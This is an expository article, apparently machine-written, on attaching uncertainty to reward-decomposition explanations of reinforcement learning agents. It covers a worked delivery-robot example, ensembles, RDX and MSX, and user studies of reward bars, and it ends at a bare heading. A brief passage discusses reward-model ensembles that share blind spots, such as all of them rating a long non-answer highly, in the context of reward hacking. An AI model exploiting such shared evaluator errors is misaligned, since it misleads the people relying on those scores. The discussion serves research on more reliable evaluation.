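# Showing model uncertainty in explanations of reinforcement learning rewards

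## Learned rewards, their explanations and the kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In many systems a neural network computes the policy, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why it chose an action. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on it. One approach explains a choice by the reward the agent expects from it, split into named parts such as travel time and safety. Those parts are estimates from limited experience, and if the explanation shows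 them as exact numbers, readers cannot tell how reliable each one is.

### A robot at a junction

Take a delivery robot that weighs speed, battery and safety. Its designers have written down the reward function: each stretch of street costs 1 point (half for time, half for battery), a near-collision with a pedestrian costs 20, and a delivered parcel earns 10. At a junction the robot can cross a crowded square, which takes two stretches, or follow a side street, which takes three. The choice depends on the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

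G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return for the side street is −1 − 0.9 + (0.81 × 9) = 5.39, since the last stretch costs 1 and earns 10. The return for the square is −1 + (0.9 × 9) = 7.1 on an uneventful trip. Suppose that on one trip in ten a pedestrian steps out during the first stretch. Near-collisions then lower the expected return for the square by 2, to 5.1. These expected returns are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. The robot takes the side street because 5.39 is higher than 5.1.

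Nobody hands the robot the figure of one in ten. It has to learn its Q-values from trips, and Q-learning, which Saulières sets out, does this by repeating one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received, s′ the next state, a′ an action available there and α a learning rate. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which adds r to the highest discounted Q-value available from the next state. Because the newer estimate relies partly on another estimate, a mistake about the square can spread to every street that leads there. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network approximates the Q-values. The widely used deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a single mean for each action. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric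 Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that this mean comes with no uncertainty estimate.

An explanation built on such numbers has the same gap. Reward decomposition, which learns a separate Q-value for each reward component, could show the robot's user that the side street is 2 points better on safety and 1.71 points worse on everything else. Both figures match what the robot computed. But if the true risk in the square is 8 per cent rather than 10, the square is worth 5.5, and the robot has taken the worse route even though its explanation seems sound.

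### Two meanings of a learned reward

The robot knows its reward function and learns only to forecast future rewards. Other systems have to learn the reward function too. Their designers may not know how many points to assign to frightening a pedestrian, but they can show people pairs of recorded trips, ask which trip was better, and fit a function to the answers. This function is called a reward model, and it predicts how much reward an outcome, action or answer deserves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with human judgements, distinguishes a reward model from a value function, which forecasts the return from a state, as a Q-value does from a state and an action. It sums up the reward model's task as "How good is this whole answer?" and the value function's as "How much reward remains from here?"

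When the reward function is known, uncertainty in the Q-values is about what will happen, such as how often pedestrians step out, where the robot ends up and what its policy will do later. The correct Q-values also change during training because the policy changes. With a reward model, the uncertainty is about what people want. The comparisons used to train it may be few, may come from people who disagree or make mistakes, and may not include anything like the trip being judged.

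Some systems learn both a reward model and a policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to human comparisons while training a policy to maximise the predicted reward. A forecast of future reward in such a system can perfectly match the reward model's outputs even if those outputs don't reflect what people prefer.

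### From comparisons to a reward

Preference learning fits a reward model to choices of this kind. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The contractors could also call a tie or decline to compare the clips. They typically answered in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

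The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between rewards and choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two clips, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues note the similarity to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters occasionally make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption caps the predicted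 probability at 95 per cent.

This formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a score of 4.2 for one trip is meaningful only when compared with another trip's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on held-out comparisons, on its calibration and on the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. A probability near 50 per cent may mean that people are evenly split over two trips or that the reward model was trained on nothing like them, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

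### Chance and missing knowledge

Researchers distinguish those two cases with the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to both. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains no matter how well the model is trained. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or training, and more data could reduce it.

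The robot faces both kinds of uncertainty in the square. On the next crossing, the return will be 7.1 if no pedestrian steps out and −12.9 if one does. This outcome is due to chance, and its standard deviation of 6 points will not shrink with practice. The one-in-ten figure is uncertain because the robot's experience is limited. If it rests on 20 crossings, two of them with a near-collision, its standard error is about 6.7 percentage points, which makes the Q-value of the square uncertain by about 1.3 points. The two routes differ by only 0.29 points, so 20 crossings are too few to tell which is better. After 2,000 crossings at the same rate, the uncertainty in the Q-value shrinks to about 0.13 points.

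Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that tosses coins of unknown bias. The agent can learn the biases, but the next toss remains random. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues, however, that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would become epistemic. Giving the robot a camera that sees round the corner would have the same effect. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, also accepts that extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although more data of the same kind cannot.

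More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data carry information about the situation in question. A robot that has driven only by day can make another million daytime trips without learning how people behave in the square at night. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a construction in which all the training data come from one region, where every label is a coin flip. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit, about which the first region carries no information. The uncertainty about the second region stays at one bit however much training data is collected from the first, but a single observation from the second region removes it.

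### Ensembles, and how they fail

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of models separately on the same task and measure how much they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant approach for reward models fitted to human preferences. The models start from different random settings, and often each trains on its own random resample of the data. Their predictions should converge where data are plentiful, but nothing makes them agree where data are scarce.

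Charpentier and colleagues describe how to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in Q-values. Each of K networks outputs a mean and a spread for the return. The average of the spreads estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate mean returns of 3.9, 4.8, 5.1, 5.4 and 6.3 for the square. Their average is 5.1, as before, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 between networks. If all five estimate 5.39 for the side street, two of them give the square the higher value.

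Reward models need one more step before they can be compared, because each model's rewards can be shifted by a different arbitrary constant. Two models that predict identical choices could therefore appear to disagree greatly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a training penalty that pulls the rewards of each pair of responses towards zero.

A more serious problem arises when all the models in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separately pretrained networks. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. On a summarisation task, the largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on unfamiliar outputs, which an ensemble needs, but models that shared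 a pretrained network tended to overrate the same outputs. The whole ensemble shared some errors. In one case, every model gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the user.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, put this into a formula. Let each of J reward models make an error with a part c, common to all, and a part u of its own, independent of the rest. Then

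variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second line omits the common part. If five models have a common variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.25, their average has an error variance of 1.05 and their disagreement is 0.2. If five others have no common error and an individual variance of 1, their average has an error variance of only 0.2, but their disagreement is 0.8. A user who trusted low disagreement would pick the worse ensemble. No statistic computed from the scores alone can recover the common part, because the scores would be the same if the true quality of an answer were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount. Recovering it requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human verdict.

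Young adds that disagreement can depend more on the training procedure than on how much uncertainty the data leave. In one training regime, disagreement falls to zero while uncertainty remains, and in another it reflects the random starting values, whose scale the engineer chose. Five copies of the robot's network, all trained on daytime trips, might agree closely about the square at midnight, but their agreement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

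### Calibration

How far an uncertainty estimate can be trusted depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the prediction is right. A reward model is calibrated at the 80 per cent level if, when it gives one option an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, people choose that option about 80 per cent of the time. For the robot, 90 per cent intervals for the return of a crossing should contain the actual return about nine times in ten over many crossings.

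The disagreement of an ensemble carries no such guarantee. A standard deviation of 0.8 between networks measures how far apart their predictions are, and converting it into a probability of error requires comparing predictions with outcomes. Gleave and Irving tried ensembles on language reward models in 2022 and, as Afrin and Shihab recount, found that the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error. Calibration also holds only on average. If near-collisions happen on 25 per cent of crossings when school lets out and on 5 per cent at other times, and a quarter of all crossings happen when school lets out, then a constant forecast of 10 per cent is calibrated overall but misleading for every crossing.

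### What to ask of an explanation

Suppose the robot's display now draws a band around the 2-point safety advantage of the side street. The band could show how much the outcomes of single crossings vary, in which case it will stay wide however many trips the robot makes. It could instead show the disagreement among five networks, which more trips might narrow. If the penalty for a near-collision was learned from people's comparisons, the band could also show uncertainty about that penalty. A reader who mistakes one kind of uncertainty for another will misjudge whether to wait for more data.

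The explanation also changes with the uncertainty. If further trips raise the estimated risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the square drops to 4.1 and the safety advantage of the side street grows from 2 points to 3. The robot's decision stays the same, but the stated reason for it changes. Alternatively, the estimated advantage may stay at 2 points while the band around it widens, so the robot keeps to the same route with a weaker case for taking it. A method that attaches uncertainty only to the final choice would not show either change.

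A user who sees a wide uncertainty band might send the robot across the square, ask for more test trips or ignore the band. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accurate bands do not guarantee appropriate reliance, and neither do favourable ratings, since users may like a display without making better decisions with it. Testing for appropriate reliance requires an experiment that records people's decisions with and without the band.

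## Comparing two actions by reward component

The robot can credit the side street with 2 points on safety only if it keeps safety separate from its other rewards while it learns. An ordinary agent can't do this because it receives all its rewards as a single number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) showed how an agent can learn the parts separately and how to use them to explain why it prefers one action to another. Researchers had already split rewards to speed up learning, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which presents a user study of reward bars.

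### One Q-value for each component

The method needs a reward function that is a sum of meaningful components, R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), where R_c is the reward from component c. Many reward functions already have this form. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's reward function for the computer game Dota 2, which added up more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth. When the components are combined in the program code, *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains agents in ordinary language, uses a language model to rewrite the code so that it returns each one separately.

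The agent still tries to maximise the total. It also learns Q_c(s, a), the return it expects from component c alone, and these Q-values add up to the overall one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

At the junction, with a near-collision on one crossing in ten, the robot's Q-values split as follows.

| | Time | Battery | Delivery | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | −1.355 | −1.355 | 8.1 | 0 | 5.39 |
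| Square | −0.95 | −0.95 | 9 | −2 | 5.1 |
| Difference | −0.405 | −0.405 | −0.9 | +2 | +0.29 |

The bottom row is the reward difference explanation (RDX), which Juozapaitis and colleagues define for each component as

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

and draw as a bar chart. A positive bar is a reason for the chosen action and a negative bar is a reason against it. The side street is slower, uses more battery and delivers the parcel later, but its safety advantage slightly outweighs all of that.

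### Which next action to assume

A Q-learning update looks one step ahead and uses the Q-value of the best next action. With several components, the best next action for one may be a poor one for another. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which van Seijen and colleagues published in 2017, lets each component use its own:

HRA: Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

When the robot is one street before the junction, HRA values the junction by picking the best next action separately for each reward component. For safety, this is the side street, worth 0. For time, battery and delivery, it is the square, worth a combined 7.1. HRA adds these values to get 7.1 for the junction, but the better of the two routes is worth only 5.39 because neither route has both the speed of crossing the square and the safety of avoiding it.

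Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA generally overestimates Q-values for this reason, and that its policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training. Even when HRA produces a good policy, its component values do not describe the reward that policy will receive. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) built its explanations on HRA and checked, in a driving simulation, that the agent learned about as well as one with an undivided reward, but that check cannot establish whether the component values in its explanations are accurate.

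The corrected update, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), first finds the action that the agent would really take next and then uses it for every component:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

drQ: Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

For the robot, a⁺ is the side street, so all four components now describe the same trip and sum to 5.39. The rule came from earlier work on teams of agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that under this rule each Q_c converges with probability 1 to its correct value under the optimal policy, if a table stores the Q-values, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink suitably. The theorem does not cover neural networks, for which they adapted DQN in the same way, and it describes the limit of endless training, so the component values behind a real explanation still contain errors.

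They also tested a third update, drSARSA, which uses the next action the agent took during training, even if it was a random exploratory one, so its values describe the exploring agent. If the robot sometimes wandered into the square at random while learning, its safety bars would include a risk that disappears once exploration stops.

### From a bar chart to a few reasons

An RDX with many components is hard to take in. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens it to two sets, the advantages that decide the comparison (MSX⁺) and the disadvantages that make all those advantages necessary (MSX⁻). The first step is to add up everything that counts against the chosen action:

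d = the sum of |Δ_c| over all components with Δ_c < 0

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of components whose Δ_c sum to more than d

To find MSX⁺, one adds advantages from the largest downwards until their sum exceeds d. The next step removes the weakest of them and asks which disadvantages would then win:

v = the sum of Δ_c over MSX⁺, minus the smallest Δ_c in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of components whose −Δ_c sum to more than v

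If several sets are equally small, the definition selects the one with the largest sum. For the robot, d is 1.71 and safety alone exceeds it, so MSX⁺ contains only safety. Removing safety leaves v = 0. Any disadvantage exceeds that, so MSX⁻ contains the largest one, late delivery. When an action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that it is better on every component. Read literally, however, their strict inequality would keep one advantage in MSX⁺.

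Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a similar explanation in 2009, without reward components. They assumed the worst possible value for every reason they left out, so their explanations need more reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the values the agent predicted, because the agent's preference is based on them. Their explanations are shorter and closer to the agent's computation, but any error in the predictions carries over into the list of reasons.

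### Finding faults in trained agents

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three updates in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. Because the rules of the grid are fully known, they could compute the correct component values for each agent's current policy and compare them with the learned ones. The average difference fell almost to zero for the network versions of drQ and drSARSA, and both learned the optimal policy. HRA's difference stayed large, and its policy failed.

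In the cell directly below the best treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ended. The reason was visible in the reward components but not in their total. The agent's treasure predictions were similar to those of the other agents, but it also predicted gold from every action that did not end the episode. The gold component was computed as if the agent would go back for the gold, and the treasure component as if it would take the treasure.

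In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the reward had eight components: one for crashing, one for landing safely, two for fuel and four shaping rewards, which are extra points that guide learning, such as those for staying close to the landing pad. The drQ and drSARSA agents landed safely. Near the pad, where preventing a crash should have mattered most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of shaping rewards for velocity and distance. The HRA agent preferred to switch its engines off and crash, which avoided further penalties for fuel and speed.

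HRA also learned large positive Q-values for some components that could only lose points, such as the velocity penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these errors to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. This is direct evidence that a component's Q-value can be badly wrong, but its sign reveals such errors only for components that can only gain or only lose points.

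These case studies were meant for experts looking for faults in a particular agent. Exact numbers suit that purpose, since the HRA agent did predict gold and an error bar would not have improved the diagnosis. A user deciding whether to follow the agent's advice needs to know whether a reported safety advantage is reliable, because the display can show the agent's computation accurately even when that advantage is an accident of training. Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the error of component values in Cliffworld, where they could calculate the true values, but their explanations do not show that error.

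### How errors carry over into differences

Suppose an engineer retrains the robot's network many times on fresh data. As in any ensemble, the variance of each Q-value across these networks stands for its epistemic uncertainty. For a bar in the RDX, the variance is

Var(Δ_c) = Var(Q_c(s, a₁)) + Var(Q_c(s, a₂)) − 2 Cov(Q_c(s, a₁), Q_c(s, a₂))

The covariance is positive when the same networks overestimate both actions. Suppose two routes have safety values of −4 and −5, each with a standard error of 1. If their errors are independent, the difference of 1 has a standard error of 1.41 and could easily be noise. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is more than twice its standard error of 0.45. A chart with separate error bars on the two values would look the same in both cases.

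*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on when software agents should act or hold back, splits the squared error of the predicted action values into an error in their average and an error in the differences between them. The error in the average is harmless because adding the same constant to every action's value changes neither the best action nor any difference between actions. If the robot overestimates both routes by 3 points, its squared errors sum to 18, all from the error in the average, so its choice and its RDX are still correct.

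The variance of the total difference, Δ = Σ Δ_c, depends on how errors in different components go together:

Var(Δ) = Σ Var(Δ_c) + 2 Σ Cov(Δ_c, Δ_k), the second sum running over each pair of components once

Because this is a sum, the effect of correlation is reversed. If two bars each have a standard error of 1, their total has a standard error of 1.95 when the correlation is 0.9, and 0.45 when it is −0.9. A reader cannot tell which of these applies from the error bars on the components.

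Juozapaitis and colleagues allow components to share parts of a network, which can produce positive or negative correlations between them. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, extended reward decomposition to teams of agents that set data rates for virtual-reality and similar traffic on a 5G network. They consider RDX unsuited to actions that adjust a continuous value, as these may, so they proposed their own measure, reward difference fluctuation explanations. To save computation, they also replaced separate networks with one that shares its first layers between all components, so a flaw in those layers can distort every bar at once.

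Strong negative correlations can come from the corrected update itself, when the agent is close to indifferent about a later choice. Go back to the street before the junction and compare two networks, one that estimates the risk in the square at 10 per cent and one that estimates it at 8. The first plans to take the side street and the second plans to cross the square. Discounted by one step, the components they predict from the junction onwards are

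| Estimated risk | Safety | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| 8 per cent | −1.44 | 6.39 | 4.95 |

The two networks' total values for approaching the junction differ by only 0.1. However, the networks divide that value very differently between the reward components, with estimates that differ by about 1.5 in opposite directions.

### A stable decision with an unstable explanation

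In this hypothetical example, a robot compares two routes. It estimates that its preferred route is better by 5.2 points on safety and 3.0 on ride smoothness, but worse by 4.0 on time and 1.0 on battery, for a total advantage of 3.2. Only the safety difference is uncertain, with a standard error of 1, because near-collisions are rare and the robot has seen few.

The disadvantages add up to 5.0. The safety advantage of 5.2 outweighs them by itself, so MSX⁺ contains only safety. To imitate retraining the network, we can draw the safety difference repeatedly from a normal distribution with mean 5.2 and standard deviation 1. If a draw falls below 5.0, safety is no longer enough and MSX⁺ must also include smoothness. The robot prefers the other route only if the draw falls below 2.0.

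| Safety difference | Share of draws | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 57.9% | Safety | Time |
| 4 to 5 | 30.6% | Safety, smoothness | Time, battery |
| 2 to 4 | 11.4% | Safety, smoothness | Time |
| Below 2 | 0.07% | Robot prefers the other route | |

MSX⁺ grows from one reason to two in about 42 per cent of draws, but the decision changes in fewer than 1 in 1,000. A user who saw only the original explanation could conclude that smoothness was irrelevant, but if the robot were retrained and chose the same route, its explanation might list smoothness as essential.

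The decision holds as long as the total advantage is above zero, and here it is 3.2. MSX⁺ is sufficient as long as its advantages exceed all the disadvantages combined. Its margin is the total advantage minus the advantages left out, which is 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2. Leaving out an advantage always reduces this margin, so MSX⁺ can become insufficient while the decision still holds.

The size of the gap depends on the numbers. If all four differences had independent standard errors of 1, the total would have a standard error of 2 and the decision would change in 5.5 per cent of draws. The original junction has no gap because safety is the side street's only advantage, so MSX⁺ leaves no advantage out. The decision and MSX⁺ both fail once the safety advantage drops below 1.71. After 20 crossings, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, that happens in roughly 41 per cent of draws. The two displays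 would look much alike, each showing safety as the single decisive reason and about equally likely to fail, even though the user can rely on the route in the first case and the choice is close to even in the second.

### Small differences in published explanations

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an RDX for Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one scene it prefers moving left to moving left while striking:

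| | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Lu and colleagues report a spread for their agents' game scores but none for these differences. If each difference had a standard error of 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gopher difference would be almost eight standard errors from zero, leaving little doubt about its sign. The ground difference would be less than one standard error from zero, with about a 17 per cent chance of being positive under a normal distribution around the estimate. If the errors were independent, the total would have a standard error of 0.07, leaving little doubt about which action the agent prefers. But the reader still couldn't tell whether moving left gives up some ground reward for more gopher reward or is better on both components.

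An error of 0.05 is an assumption, though one figure in the same paper makes it seem less arbitrary. This agent learned its component rewards as well as its Q-values, and it trained its component Q-values on the predicted rewards. In the next scene, it predicted a ground reward of 0.199 when the true value was 0.15, an error of 0.049. A single error in an immediate reward does not estimate the standard error of a Q-value difference, but this one is as large as the bar in question.

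The sign of a difference can also be reported wrongly after training. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, turns the differences into bar charts, template sentences and prompts for a language model. Its sample prompt compares two blue cubes that a robot arm could pick up. The chosen cube scores 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and the other scores 0.577 and 0.426. The prompt lists the differences as −0.02 and −0.09, but the shape difference should be +0.09. The listed differences imply that the robot chose the cube that was worse on both components, although the chosen cube has the higher total in the same prompt, 1.073 against 1.003. This looks like a slip in preparing the example, and comparing the sum of the differences with the difference in totals would have caught it. That check would not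 catch an estimation error, because wrong components still add up to their own total. Even a small standard error would make the colour difference of −0.02 doubtful, but the prompt presents it in the same way as the difference of 0.54 between the chosen cube and a red one.

### Ways to show the uncertainty

The variance formulas are a reason to put intervals on the differences and not on the separate Q-values. This is easy with an ensemble, by computing the RDX in each network and reporting how much each bar and the total vary. Subtracting within each network removes any error the two actions share, and summing within it accounts for the correlations between components. The networks should all evaluate the same policy, for example by choosing a⁺ from their average. Otherwise some of the variation will come from evaluating different trips, as it did for the two networks one street before the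 junction.

Research on reward models already uses intervals of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews methods that give confidence intervals for the difference between two learned rewards, and stresses that their accuracy depends on how well the human comparisons connect the options. *RewardUQ* uses the largest and smallest plausible differences in reward to bound the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Neither splits the difference in total reward into components.

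A display could also give the probability that each difference is positive or negative. "Worse on the ground, 83 per cent likely" is easier to read than an interval that crosses zero, and it would stop readers from treating −0.047 as an established disadvantage. However, the probability doesn't show the size of the difference, and even a trivial advantage can have a near-certain sign. If the probability is the share of networks that agree on the sign, an ensemble of five can only give it in steps of 20 percentage points. Networks that agree may also all be wrong in the same way.

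For the MSX, the natural measure is how often each set recurs across the ensemble. In the constructed example, a display could show that safety alone was sufficient in 58 per cent of draws and that safety and smoothness were both needed in 42 per cent. Networks that rank the other action higher need a separate category, since no set of advantages can then outweigh the disadvantages. Estimating these shares takes many networks, because the estimate of a true share of 58 per cent has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five networks and 5 points with 100. Alternatively, the display could show the smallest set that outweighs the disadvantages in at least 95 per cent of draws. In the example, that set is safety and smoothness, which together suffice in more than 99.9 per cent. This adds one reason to the explanation, but retraining would hardly ever overturn it.

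No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these options on an RDX or MSX, with or without human readers. *EXPOSURE* (2026) explains an agent's uncertainty about its return, but it attributes that uncertainty to features the agent observes rather than to reward components. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) is the nearest parallel to the constructed example. It trained policies on identical data and found some that behaved identically but relied on different input features, so the same behaviour has several equally valid explanations.

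The closest test of recurrence comes from delivery planning. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) examined whether explanations of neural networks that choose a vehicle's next customer stay the same when the networks are trained from different random seeds. The explanations matched on the most influential customer only about half the time, but much more often on the broad type of constraint, such as time windows or vehicle capacity. Even within one network design, the type of constraint given the most weight depended on the explanation method. One method put about 60 per cent of the weight on capacity and demand, while another put the largest share, over 40 per cent, on time windows.

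Afifi's result suggests that broader categories may make reward explanations more stable too. If the robot in the constructed example merged time and battery into one "running costs" component, MSX⁻ would be the same in every draw that kept the decision. But MSX⁺ would still switch between one reason and two in 42 per cent of draws, and the user could no longer see whether the robot was giving up time or battery.

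## How people read reward bars without uncertainty

Telling a user that the side street is 2 points safer helps only if the user understands that the 2 points are a prediction that could be wrong. Three experiments, with 410 people in the final analyses, have tested how non-experts read reward bars, and all three showed the bars as exact values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* described the first experiment, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) later reported it in full.

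### Four groups and a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank in the middle of a map. On each turn the tank must attack something in one of four quadrants. The agent gains points when enemies are harmed and loses points when the tank or its friends are harmed. The agent had learned six reward components, such as damage to enemy forts, so a full display of its four options had 24 bars.

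Participants worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time, they saw the map, predicted the target and gave a reason before seeing what the agent did and any explanation their group received, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier explanations. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's Q-values. Another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and the control group got no explanation. Each group had 30 to 32 people.

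At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model. Participants earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies before friends and prefers large, healthy targets. More detailed insights earned 5 or 10 points. The researchers deducted 5 points for most misconceptions and 15 for naming the wrong objective.

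Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F(1, 59) = 8.37, p = 0.005). The published sums of squares imply a gap of about 23 points between the two groups, with a standard deviation of about 31 points within them. Anderson and colleagues report no test comparing both explanations with bars alone, so this result does not establish that the combination is better. When they compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who had not, the difference was significant (F(1, 122) = 6.45, p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (F(1, 122) = 3.00, p = 0.086).

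### The cost of more explanation

Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Those who had seen reward bars reported more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (t(90) = 2.73, p = 0.007), by about half a standard deviation. Seeing both explanations increased time pressure by more than the separate effects of bars and maps added together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports that members of the combined group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. The design may account for some of this, because the combined group had four rows of saliency maps to look at and the saliency group had one.

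At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's action worst and the control group predicted it best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A control participant chose that target because its health was lowest. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's own health, then friend against enemy, then the health of each target, and chose wrongly. No group became more accurate over the session.

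The bars helped participants with the three decisions that involved enemy tanks. Most people expected the agent to protect its allies from a tank, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of the six reward components was named for tanks, and participants who had seen the bars were more likely than the others to work out that attacking a fort would earn more.

Reward bars also drew attention away from the game. People who saw only bars often predicted the agent's action by imagining its next bars, doing so 3.5 times on average, compared with 1.0 in the saliency group. They mentioned the current map at 9.1 of the 14 decisions, compared with 11.6 in the control group. At one decision, everyone in the bars-only group predicted the wrong action. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent. Readers who reason from the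 bars and neglect the map are less likely to notice when a bar is wrong.

### A flaw that few people noticed

Some of the bars were wrong. They showed heavy losses from harm to friends even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent apparently never attacked a friend if it had any other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the agent's learning rule, SARSA, whose Q-values describe how the agent behaved while it was still exploring. One move in ten was still random at the end of training, and some of those moves hit friends.

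Only eight participants, all among the 62 who had seen reward bars, showed any sign of noticing these exaggerated losses. One thought the agent was afraid of getting a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to attack its own side. That is a sensible reading of a large penalty, but the penalty was a product of training, not caution about bad luck. Another took the large penalties to be the agent's values.

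Some participants also misunderstood what the bars predicted. The tutorial introduced them as the agent's prediction of its future score, but only 9 of the 62 participants mentioned in their final description that the agent was planning for future rewards. More may have understood this without writing it down. One participant thought the agent made its bars by predicting the attributes of the objects in each quadrant. Another thought the agent almost always chose the attack with the smallest penalty, when it chose the one with the highest total.

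One participant said they did not know how the agent arrived at its reward values and suspected the values might be flawed. The researchers recorded this as uncertainty, which earned no points because their scoring measured how well people understood the agent's method. General doubts about the agent's estimates received no credit, even though some doubt was justified for this agent.

Error bars from an ensemble would probably not have exposed the flaw, because networks trained with the same rule and the same rate of random moves would all have learned it. Comparing the predicted losses with the points the agent actually lost after it stopped exploring would be a better check.

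### Recognising an agent's priorities

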